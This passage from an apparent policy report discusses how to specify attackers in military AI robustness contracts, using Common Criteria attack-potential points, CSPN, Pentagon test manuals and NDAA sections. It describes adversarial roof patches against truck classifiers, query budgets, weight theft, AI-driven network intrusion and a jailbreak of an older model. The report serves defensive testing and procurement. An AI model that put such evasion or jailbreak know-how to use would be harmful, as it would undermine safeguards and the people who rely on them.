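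Even so, $168 in 2013 was within the price range of a toolkit that exploited known flaws, the mark of a Tier I attacker. In 2026 the same amount paid for a successful attack on a hardened network through routes that the designers had not prepared. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. That closely resembles what the board expected of skilled, well-funded people in Tiers III and IV. After preliminary tests of an Astra model before its release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

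Other results show that success on one network does not extend to every target. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that involve attacking real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless concluded from the Zero Energy result that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

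The $168 is also a different kind of figure from the board's. The board estimated the investment an attacker needs to reach a tier, whereas the institute measured the cost of running a model that OpenAI had already paid to develop. An enemy who rents or steals such a model avoids most of the investment, much as a proxy does when a state gives it tools. The main obstacle is then getting a model without safeguards or defeating the safeguards it has. The institute's testers took six hours to jailbreak the older GPT-5.5, so an estimate of the enemy's budget should include expert time as well as computing costs.

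Cheap attacks also make scale a weaker way to tell the tiers apart. If the average cost is close to the $168 median, 100 attempts on different networks would cost about $17,000. A small group could then run the network part of an operation on a scale that once required a large organisation. Bribing an engineer or altering a chip in a factory still takes people and physical access, so AI has probably narrowed the gaps among Tiers I to IV more than it has made Tiers V and VI easier to reach.

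The most direct effect on an AI robustness requirement is through the theft of weights. If cheaper hacking raised the small group's chance of theft from 1% to 30%, its overall chance of success in the earlier example would rise from 11% to 34%, even with the same classifier. The size of a truck's roof and the number of drone passes over it would not change, so the buyer would need to revise the assumptions about stolen knowledge first, and might require a white-box test even for a system expected to face only low-tier enemies.

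Tiers can become outdated during a single purchase, because a weapon can take years to develop and attackers' tools can improve within months. The first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network did so only in April 2026, eight months before the Zero Energy report. A supplier who bid that April to resist a "limited" attacker might face a far more capable one, under the same label, at the acceptance test in December. Fixing the budget in dollars would not solve this, because the same sum buys a better attack once a better model appears. The contract therefore needs to date its assumptions about the enemy's tools and specify who pays for retesting when those tools improve.

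## Grading an attack by points in security certification

Security certifiers grade an attack by what it takes to carry out. Adversary tiers grade the enemy instead, so someone still has to judge which attacks that enemy could manage. The best-known method for grading attacks is in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is part of the Common Criteria, a set of international rules for certifying the security of IT products such as smartcards. Evaluators use the methodology to work out the "attack potential" that each attack requires. An attack carried out in the same way gets the same score whether the attacker is a major state or a lone hobbyist.

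### The point table

Evaluators give points for five factors and add them up.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
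| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several kinds of bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is what the developer shares with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity is how much access to the product the attack needs. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and "difficult" if it needs at least a month of access or at least 100 copies.

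Before the evaluation, the author of the security requirements chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, from VAN.1 to VAN.5. If an attack works, its point total then determines whether it is serious enough to fail the product.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
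| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A high total is good for the supplier because it means the attack is hard to carry out. The product fails if even one successful attack has too low a total, so the result depends on the easiest one.

The methodology says these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table. The table has no row for motivation, partly because motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack. A contract that uses the points should name the edition, since ISO (2026) published a new edition of the parallel international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, in May.

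### Two attacks on one classifier

Suppose a drone carries an image classifier meant to recognise enemy trucks, and two attackers each design a printed sheet for truck roofs to fool it. The first is an expert who has stolen the classifier's weights and spends three weeks designing the sheet. The second is a team of three proficient people who know only what the supplier has published. They spend five days designing their sheet on downloaded surrogate models and never query the real classifier.

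| Factor | Expert with stolen weights | Team with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21 (High)** | **4 (Basic)** |

The expert's score depends heavily on how evaluators classify the weights. If only a few named engineers could open the file, the weights count as critical knowledge, which adds 11 points. If several teams at the supplier worked with them, they count as sensitive, which adds 7 and lowers the total to 17, or Moderate. The equipment rating is also uncertain. Free attack software on an ordinary computer is standard, but the methodology counts hundreds of linked PCs, or more extensive attack programs, as specialised. That would add 4 points and could raise the total to 25, or Beyond High. Two careful evaluators could therefore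 score the same attack so differently that one would fail the product at VAN.4 and the other would pass it at VAN.5.

It is also unclear whether the time spent stealing the weights should be added to the three weeks. If the expert first spent six months breaking into the supplier's network, counting those months would raise the elapsed-time score from 4 points to 19. But the 11 points for critical knowledge already reflect how hard the weights are to get, so adding the six months would arguably count the same obstacle twice.

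The team's score is less sensitive. Several proficient people still count as proficient, so a team of 30 would get no more points for expertise than a team of three. If one member were an expert, the total would be 7, which is still Basic. If the team also needed several days with a captured drone, evaluators might add 4 points for a moderate window of opportunity, bringing the total to 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. Or they might add nothing, because nobody can catch the team using a drone it already has.

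If both sheets work, the classifier fails at every level because the team's attack scores only 4 points. If only the expert's sheet works, the classifier can pass VAN.4 even though an attacker with the weights can defeat it. The methodology's term for such a weakness is a residual vulnerability, one that the assumed attacker cannot exploit. Treating it as residual is reasonable while the weights stay secret, but if someone publishes them, the same three weeks of expert work score only 10 points. If someone obtains the finished design and prints it in an afternoon, the attack scores 0 points.

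A passing grade can therefore go out of date without any change to the classifier. Common Criteria has a partial remedy for products built from already evaluated components. Evaluators need not reinvestigate old public weaknesses unless it is apparent that exploiting them has become significantly easier, for example because of new technology. A military contract could likewise require an attack to be rescored when it is apparent that it has become significantly easier, for example because the weights have leaked or a better attack tool has been released.

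### Success rates, sizes and queries

Security evaluators mostly ask whether an attacker can defeat a protection, whereas the success of an attack on a classifier is measured as a rate. The point table does not account for luck. An evaluator may depart from the standard rating if an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, but attacks on classifiers normally involve some chance. Classifiers also get some unaltered images wrong, so if one error counted as a successful attack, almost any classifier would fail against an attack rated at close to zero points.

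The buyer therefore has to set a minimum success rate before anyone scores the attack. Suppose the team's sheet hides a truck on 12% of drone passes and the expert's hides it on 45%. If the contract counts an attack as successful above 10%, the team's sheet qualifies, the easiest successful attack scores 4, and the classifier fails every level. If the threshold is 20%, only the expert's sheet qualifies, the score rises to 21, and the classifier passes four levels.

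The table has no row for the size of the change either. A sheet covering the roof and a sheet covering the whole truck can receive the same points, though the larger one will often take less effort to get working. However, the methodology has evaluators start by defining the possible attack scenarios, and they could include a limit there, such as "one square metre on the roof".

Queries affect the score only through time and the window of opportunity. Common Criteria illustrates this with an attacker who guesses another user's four-digit PIN at a terminal. The rules on choosing a PIN leave 5,026 possibilities, and a lockout limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. The methodology gives this attack 1 point in total, although its table appears to give 2, one for taking up to a week and one for easy access.

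The same arithmetic works for the black-box attacks that Ilyas and colleagues ran on Inception-v3. The table below converts their median query counts into points for elapsed time, leaving out the time needed to develop the attack.

| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Time at 60 an hour | Points | Time at 100 a second | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 11,550 | 8 days | 2 | 2 minutes | 0 |
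| The top class and its score | 49,624 | 34 days | 7 | 8 minutes | 0 |
| The top label only | 2.7 million | 5 years | 19 | 7.5 hours | 0 |

Hiding the scores adds 17 points when an enemy is limited to 60 queries an hour, but none when the enemy can run a captured copy of the model at 100 queries a second. The points therefore measure the query limit as much as the model.

Suppliers who retrain often might try to claim "None", the top grade for the window of opportunity, but they should first have to test old attacks on the new version. The methodology's example of this grade is a secret key that changes every week when the attack takes two weeks. Monthly retraining may not make a six-week attack impossible in the same way, because a retrained classifier usually resembles its predecessor, whereas a new key is unrelated to the old one. An attack designed on the old classifier may therefore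 still work on the new one.

### Adapting the table to a technology

Certifiers have already changed the table for smartcards. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, issued the current version as *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, compared the smartcard table with the general one. The smartcard table scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it on another card, and time spent on each use earns more points than time spent on discovery. Less than a day earns 1 point for discovery and 3 for use, and more than four months earns 6 for discovery and 10 for use.

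This division would suit printed patches. The expert spends three weeks on the design once, and each further truck needs only another printout. A single total of 21 does not show how little work each repeat takes. GlobalPlatform regards attacks that scale as catastrophic for connected devices, and says the existing approach has not really considered attacks with several parts. DARPA's SABER test team combines attacks in this way.

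Work on a table for AI has begun. In March 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the international working group responsible for these evaluation standards, listed project ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology". A related project, ISO/IEC 26160, is meant to extend the evaluation standards to AI functions. Buyers who want to use points in a contract before such a standard is ready will have to agree with the supplier on how to classify model weights, surrogate models and captured copies.

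### Testing for a fixed number of days

Fixed-time evaluation is a more direct model for a contract, because it limits the testers' work in advance. CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 helps evaluate the cybersecurity of ICT products* (2022) introduced the European standard EN 17640, which describes how to examine a product within a period set at the start. The standard covers all three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity law (basic, substantial and high). According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it also defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task. EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026) records that an amended version took effect in Estonia in July 2026.

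France has run a scheme of this kind since 2008. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, calls it first-level security certification (CSPN, from the French). ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) sets the normal budget at 25 person-days within eight weeks. Products whose essential security functions rely on cryptography get another 10 person-days. ANSSI or the laboratory can propose a different figure, for instance if a product has many functions to test, but it must stay between 15 and 60 person-days.

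Several of the scheme's other rules would also help in an acceptance test:

- The supplier cannot update the product during the evaluation, so nobody can patch a weakness halfway through.
- The company paying for the evaluation cannot contact the laboratory about the work unless the laboratory asks, and sees no results until ANSSI has validated them.
- Testers check the easiest attacks before trying complicated ones.
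- A certificate lasts three years and covers one exact version. A cheaper procedure can decide whether it extends to a later version.

The last rule would matter a great deal for AI, because a supplier who retrains a classifier every month would produce 36 versions during the life of one certificate. The contract would have to specify which changes require a new test.

CSPN combines the fixed budget with the point table. ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) uses the Common Criteria values for every factor except equipment, where specialised software scores 2 points. A product fails if a successful attack scores 13 or less. Under that rule, the drone's classifier would fail because of the team's roof sheet but not because of the expert's.

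The testers' budget can be much smaller than the attacker's. An attack that takes a proficient attacker three months using public information scores 10 points for time and 3 for expertise, 13 in total. The product should fail if such an attack succeeds, but the laboratory normally has only 25 person-days to find it. Specialists with the product's documentation may work faster than the attacker, and the methodology lets evaluators estimate some of the effort instead of carrying out the whole attack. They can still miss the attack, and ANSSI warns that an evaluation cannot guarantee that a product has no exploitable weakness. A contract should therefore state both budgets, for example "the system must resist three months of work by a proficient attacker, and the tester will spend 40 person-days looking for such an attack".

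CSPN is a precedent for specifying an attacker's budget, but not for testing AI. ANSSI refuses to certify technologies for which it has no established body of knowledge about attacks and defences. It therefore does not evaluate how well a product analyses or detects things, and gives file filtering and intrusion detection as examples. It considers such functions only as ways an attacker could get into the product. This exclusion would probably also cover a filter that looks for prompt injections, and might cover an image classifier.

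### Which attackers could steal the weights

Giving critical knowledge 11 points assumes that weights are hard to steal, but the difficulty depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of how to protect the most advanced AI models, defines five categories of attacker by "operational capacity" and five levels of security. The top category, OC5, covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. Such an operation could involve up to about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. They could work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades.

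The RAND categories describe a single operation, so they are more useful for judging a particular theft than the Defense Science Board's tiers, which describe an enemy's total resources. A state capable of a $1 billion operation would be unlikely to spend that much to steal a classifier that recognises trucks, though it might to steal a model that guides missile defences. Common Criteria points do not distinguish between the most capable attackers. Experts in two fields who work for seven months already score 27 points, which is rated Beyond High, and a thousand experts working for years would score no more for time and expertise.

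For an AI robustness requirement, the categories serve only to decide whether the tester should have the weights. The buyer estimates the strongest operation that the enemy would mount to get this model, then asks whether the supplier's security could stop it. If it could not, the requirement should assume white-box testing. Knowing the weights should then add no points to an attack's score, and the expert's attack falls from 21 points to 10. The buyer can skip the estimate if the weights are already public or the enemy is likely to recover them from a captured drone.

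Other information about a model can leak even if its weights are safe. A later study by RAND applies the five categories to the theft of algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model. A supplier can store weights in one guarded place, but these insights are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They could include whether the supplier used adversarial training. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, knowing this helped an attacker without the weights choose a better surrogate. A buyer can therefore reasonably tell the tester how the supplier trained the model while withholding the weights.

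## What Pentagon guidance and US law ask for

A US programme office specifying an attacker must also follow the Pentagon's testing rules and federal law. The Pentagon requires testers to try certain kinds of attack and helps them get the supplier's model weights, and Congress has ordered new policies on AI security. The office still has to decide what the attacker knows, how many queries it can make, how much it can change and how long it can work.

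### Required attacks without limits

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers two kinds of testing for AI-enabled systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works in realistic conditions for the troops who will use it. Live fire testing examines how well the system survives attack. It once mainly involved firing weapons at the system, but now includes cyber and electronic attacks.

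Live fire tests of an AI system must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, and testers must consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors. The manual sets no query limit, perturbation limit or hours of effort for any of these. A tester could therefore meet the evasion requirement with either a one-step attack on a hundred images or three months of work on a printed patch.

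The manual's glossary leaves unclear what the tester must do. It defines interrogation as "questioning or querying an AI system to obtain information, insights, or responses", which covers ordinary use as well as attacks. It defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, whereas in security research, model extraction means copying a model by querying it. A tester who followed the glossary literally could satisfy the extraction requirement with routine data analysis, so a contract should define both terms itself.

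The list of attacks is mandatory only for live fire testing. The manual says that testers who examine the model as a separate component "may" track its performance under adversarial attack. A programme that does no live fire testing could read this to mean that such attacks are optional.

The manual is more helpful on what testers receive. Programme managers must give them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations also help shape contracts so that the government obtains the architecture, trained parameters and training methods. Together, these materials are everything a white-box tester needs, but the stated purpose of providing them is to check the supplier's performance results. A supplier could object if a test team used the parameters to design attacks, so the contract should permit both uses.

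Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees. A buyer could likewise withhold its test attacks from the supplier, because a supplier who sees them beforehand can retrain against those attacks alone, as RAND did with its radar reflectors.

The manual uses a mission-based risk assessment to choose the attacker and help set the scope of the tests. The programme office could record its assumptions about the attacker in that assessment, before anyone writes the test plan. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it does not cover the language-model agents that prompt injections target. The Pentagon intends to update the manual as test procedures mature.

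Developmental testing happens earlier, while the supplier is still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams to help make requirements testable in principle and feasible to test in practice. A clause that requires robustness against every patch of up to one square metre is clear, but nobody can try every patch, so the clause also needs to state how much testing to do.

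The guidebook has a section on the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central AI office. The frameworks focus on four areas: the AI model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and operational testing. Anyone reporting a robustness figure should state which of these it describes, since results can differ between them as widely as they did between RAND's digital and printed patches.

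### A list of attackers to choose from

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps officials decide whether an AI system is secure enough to operate. An appendix lists 23 threats to systems in use, drawn from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research organisation MITRE maintains. Several entries correspond to parts of a threat model:

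| Entry in the guide | What it implies about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Full model access | Has the weights (white-box) |
| Discover model family | Learns roughly what kind of model it is |
| Train proxy model | Builds a surrogate |
| Model inference API access | Can submit queries |
| Verify attack | Can rehearse the attack before using it |
| Physical environment access | Can change objects in the scene |

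A programme office could go through the list and give a reason for each entry it leaves out. For a fixed camera at a base, it might keep physical access and exclude queries, because outsiders never see the camera's output. It would then have to add figures, such as the size of a patch or the number of rehearsals.

The guide leaves this choice to the office. System owners select the measures that are appropriate and feasible, and each Pentagon organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The army and the air force could therefore buy the same classifier and assume different attackers. This matters when one organisation reuses another's security evidence, which the Pentagon encourages to avoid repeating tests. The guide calls for a review of whether the evidence suits the new use, and that review should cover the assumed attacker. If the air force tested the classifier against an enemy who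 could not query it, the results would be weak evidence of its security in an army vehicle that the enemy is likely to capture.

The guide's remedies are mostly ordinary cybersecurity measures. It gives the same general advice for all 23 threats, including controlling the system's configuration, checking users' identities, encrypting data and monitoring. These measures can keep an intruder away from the weights or limit the number of queries, but they don't stop an attacker from painting a truck to fool the system.

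Two of the guide's recommended controls could cover that threat if the programme office specifies them carefully. One is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. The other requires the developer to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities. The Pentagon takes both from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which leaves blanks in the second for the threats to assume and the depth of the analysis. The office could fill these blanks with the attacker's knowledge, access and budget.

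Monitoring also affects the query budget. Under the Department of Defense's tailoring guide, monitoring should detect hostile queries, but officials may accept the risk of operating without it if they document their reasons. If the responsible official has waived monitoring, the tester should not rely on a supplier's claim that the enemy can make only a limited number of queries.

### Testing with inside help and testing as the enemy

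The Pentagon's cyber operational testing already uses two assessments to separate a system's weaknesses from what a particular enemy could do to it. In the first, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work with the programme office and the people who run the system to find as many weaknesses as possible in the time available. They read design documents, interview administrators and scan the network from inside.

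In the second, called an adversarial assessment, a red team (a group that plays the enemy) imitates a threat that intelligence analysts have described. A military unit uses and defends the system during the attack. Testers record which weaknesses the red team exploited and whether the unit could still carry out its mission.

Each assessment makes up for a limitation of the other. Testers with inside help may find a serious flaw that no likely enemy could reach. A red team without that help may run out of time and miss a flaw that an enemy with two years to prepare would find.

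The same pairing could work for an AI model:

1. A cooperative team receives the weights, the training data and a description of the defences. It measures attack success at several perturbation limits, using gradient attacks and at least one attack that relies only on the model's answers.
2. Intelligence analysts and the programme office state what the expected enemy knows, can reach and can spend. If the programme has a threat tier from the Cyber Survivability Endorsement, they turn it into figures at this point.
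3. An adversarial team attacks the complete system within those limits while its normal crew operates it.

Suppose a contract allows a patch of one square metre to hide a truck on no more than 20% of drone passes. The cooperative team uses the classifier's weights to design a patch that hides the truck on 60% of passes. The adversarial team, which has only public information and a surrogate, hides it on 12%. The classifier is adequate against the enemy that the analysts described, but only while that enemy lacks the weights. Together, the two figures show the buyer how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

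| Cooperative test | Adversarial test | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The system withstood the attacks that both teams tried |
| Fail | Pass | Protection depends on the enemy's limited knowledge, access or time |
| Pass | Fail | The first team missed an attack, or the weakness lies outside the model |
| Fail | Fail | The system is vulnerable even to the expected enemy |

The contract should state which test decides acceptance. If the enemy will probably capture a working copy, the cooperative result is the safer basis. If the supplier can show that the weights will stay secret and the enemy will get no copy, the adversarial result may be enough. The buyer can then use the cooperative result to plan for a leak.

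Some features of AI make it harder to pair cooperative and adversarial tests. As in DARPA's SABER exercises, people who have studied a model's weights cannot then play an enemy who lacks them, so the two tests need different teams. Repairs are also less precise. An engineer can often fix a software flaw with a small patch and check that it has gone, but retraining a classifier against one attack changes its behaviour on many other inputs and may leave it vulnerable to a slightly different attack. If the supplier retrains the model after the cooperative test, testers must repeat that test with new attacks before the adversarial team starts.

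The adversarial test can also include the crew. An operator who sees a strange pattern on a roof may look again at a vehicle that the classifier ignored, which cannot happen in a cooperative test of the model alone. The supplier can therefore get a better result in the adversarial test even if both teams use the same patch. The report should record how often the crew noticed something that the classifier missed.

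### Three orders from Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains three orders relevant to attacks on AI. The 180-day deadlines below run from that date.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
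| 1512 | Report to Congress on its current AI security practices | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop a security framework that will bind AI contractors | None for the framework; progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Name organisations to lead on particular uses of AI | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Complete a standard assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
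| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the security policy to address seven named threats. They include prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with a model, copying it through queries, and model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. Evasion of an image classifier is not among the seven. The Pentagon can add it, since the list is open-ended, but a policy that covered only the named threats could leave out the patches and reflectors that RAND and others tested.

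The policy must also set standards for testing how well AI systems resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Those standards would be a suitable place to require every test report to state the attacker's knowledge, access and budgets, although Congress did not order this. Congress also did not order the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report, so a supplier may first see the new standards in a contract. A programme office drafting a requirement should ask the Pentagon's chief information officer for whatever is in force.

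*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) deals mainly with theft and tampering. The framework it requires must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest cyber attackers most. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that given to national security systems, the government's category for its most sensitive military and intelligence computers. The protected items include source code, weights, training data and details of the training methods, the main things a threat model lists under "knowledge".

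Software for evaluating an AI system's trustworthiness is also protected. This is sensible because a tester's collection of successful attacks would be very useful to an enemy.

Better security can greatly reduce the overall risk without changing the model. In the earlier example of DARPA's test vehicle, cutting the chance of theft from 20% to 5% would lower the attack's overall chance of success from 26% to 14%:

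0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%

An enemy who did steal the weights would still succeed 90% of the time. The framework can therefore support withholding the weights from an adversarial test team, but it cannot replace the cooperative test. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of stricter security against how much it would slow AI development, so the final requirements may be weaker than a buyer would like.

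The assessment framework in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) is the most promising place for a common threat model. It must contain performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The team could, for example, require a white-box test for any classifier that helps select targets. Congress left such choices to the team, which has until June 2027 to make them.

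The compulsory assessments will miss some weapons because they cover only "major" AI systems. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would be serious. A classifier on a small fleet of drones with 200 operators would not qualify, even if its errors were very dangerous. The team must also write guidelines for models that the Pentagon is considering for future use, and this requirement applies regardless of how many users a model has.

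Section 1532 of the same act could limit the testers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, it bars the department from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from other covered companies and countries. An enemy may well use a Chinese open-weight model to design its attacks, but a Pentagon test team would probably need a waiver to do the same. The law allows waivers case by case for purposes such as research and evaluation. The programme office should request one before the test period begins, or the team may have to use a different surrogate model from the enemy's.

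### Contractor certification on hold

Section 1513 is meant to apply to suppliers through the Pentagon's acquisition regulations and, where feasible, to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* notes that the Pentagon finalised CMMC in autumn 2025 and expected it to cover the entire defence industry.

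In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, which would have required outside assessors to confirm contractors' compliance from that autumn. Contractors had complained about the cost, especially to small and medium-sized firms. A task force is reviewing the whole programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that by September the task force had more than 1,100 responses from industry, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause and some degree of reform.

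During the pause, contractors mostly assess themselves against an existing NIST standard, and the government checks some of them. This weakens the evidence for any threat model that assumes the enemy lacks the weights. A supplier who asks for a black-box acceptance test is asking the buyer to trust its network security, perhaps mainly on the basis of its own assessment. The buyer could pay for an independent test of the network where the weights are stored. If that is too expensive or too slow, the buyer could have the tester given the weights, so that the acceptance test doesn't assume the network is secure.

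The halt does not cancel section 1513. Congress told the Pentagon to amend its acquisition regulations "or take other similar action", so the department could still impose new AI security requirements on suppliers before CMMC is reformed.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in September that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". Davies wants continuous assessment that keeps pace with the threat. The same reasoning applies to robustness tests, because a result can go out of date as soon as someone steals the model's weights.

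Davies also criticised CMMC for concentrating on data and ignoring the machinery on production lines. This omission is serious for AI because an enemy who reaches the computer that loads software onto new drones could install an altered classifier on every one without stealing the original. Testing a single drone before the change would not reveal it. A contract can require the supplier to prove that each delivered drone carries exactly the version that passed testing, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model file.

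### The fiscal 2027 act

Congress considered wording closer to a robustness requirement in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".

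That phrase improves on a general demand for robustness because it rules out a test in which nobody attacks the system. It still lets the tester choose the attacker, and researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, only one of which requires querying the delivered system. Under the Pentagon's budget request, the office would also have had to take on this work with two-thirds less money.

The Senate draft would have created a repository of AI failures and near misses. A House subcommittee proposed a similar programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Such records could improve threat models considerably, because analysts now have to guess how many queries or attempts an enemy will make and could check those guesses against a few years of reported attacks. The records would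 still omit attacks that nobody noticed, such as a patch that hid a vehicle.

The subcommittee also wanted the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force, to require testing and "rapid revalidation". Suppliers who retrain often would need a quick way to show that a new version still resists attack. For minor updates, a buyer could rerun the stored attacks and design some new ones, reserving the full pair of assessments for major changes.

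By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a section on an alternative test pathway for selected weapons programmes and a pilot programme for automated tools that manage the security of AI systems' data. The pilot concerns protecting data from theft, not how a classifier responds to an adversarial patch.

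A programme office should check the enacted text before citing the Senate's phrase "adaptive adversaries" in a contract, because a committee draft is not binding. Even if the phrase becomes law, the office will need to specify the attacker's knowledge, access and budget before a tester can apply it.

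## A worked contract clause and what the cases share

None of the experiments, exercises and rulebooks described so far sets every limit that a robustness requirement needs, so a programme office cannot simply copy one into a contract. In the table, "fixed" means someone set the value in advance, "varied" means researchers compared several values, "measured" means the value was one of the results, and "open" means someone still has to choose it.

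| Case | Knowledge | Queries | Size of change | Time and money | Attempts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues at RAND, knowledge test | Varied | Fixed at none | Not stated | Open | Open | None |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Fixed | Measured | Fixed | Open | Open | None |
| RobustBench | Fixed | Unlimited | Fixed | Open | Open | None |
| Anthropic's tests with Shade | Partly fixed | Same as attempts | Does not apply | Open | Fixed | None |
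| DARPA's SABER | Varied | Open | Open | Measured | Open | None for the vehicle |
| Adversary tiers | Open | Open | Open | Graded | Open | None |
| Common Criteria | Measured | Measured as time and access | Open | Time measured | Open | Fixed |
| France's CSPN | Measured | Measured as time and access | Open | Fixed for testers | Open | Fixed |
| The Pentagon's test manual | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

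Only the two certification schemes have a pass mark, and they leave open how much of the input an attacker may change. RobustBench sets an exact limit on that change but has no pass mark. Outside language-model testing, hardly anyone counts an attacker's attempts.

Pentagon officials have left some of these gaps on purpose. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the department's central AI office, requires developers to set criteria for trusting a system but prescribes none. This makes sense because the framework has to cover everything from logistics software to drones.

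Most of the experiments measure how often a given attacker succeeds, whereas SABER and Common Criteria start with an attack and record what was needed to carry it out. The clause below caps the success rate and leaves the test report to record what a working attack requires.

Across the cases, knowledge of the model helps an attacker most when the model is defended, and printed attacks usually do worse than digital ones. The cases differ on how worried a buyer should be. RAND saw little risk from attacks that hide objects. The National Academies likewise found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed air force systems, but warned that an attack built on a more accessible model may still transfer. DARPA considers the risk on the battlefield "largely unknown", because researchers have mostly worked under far more controlled conditions.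 These views are easier to reconcile once each is tied to a particular attacker, and a contract clause has to specify an attacker too.

### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose an army is buying a detector that finds trucks in video from a small drone. The detector, the values in the clause and the test results are all invented for illustration. The first draft of the requirement reads, "The detector shall be robust to adversarial attack."

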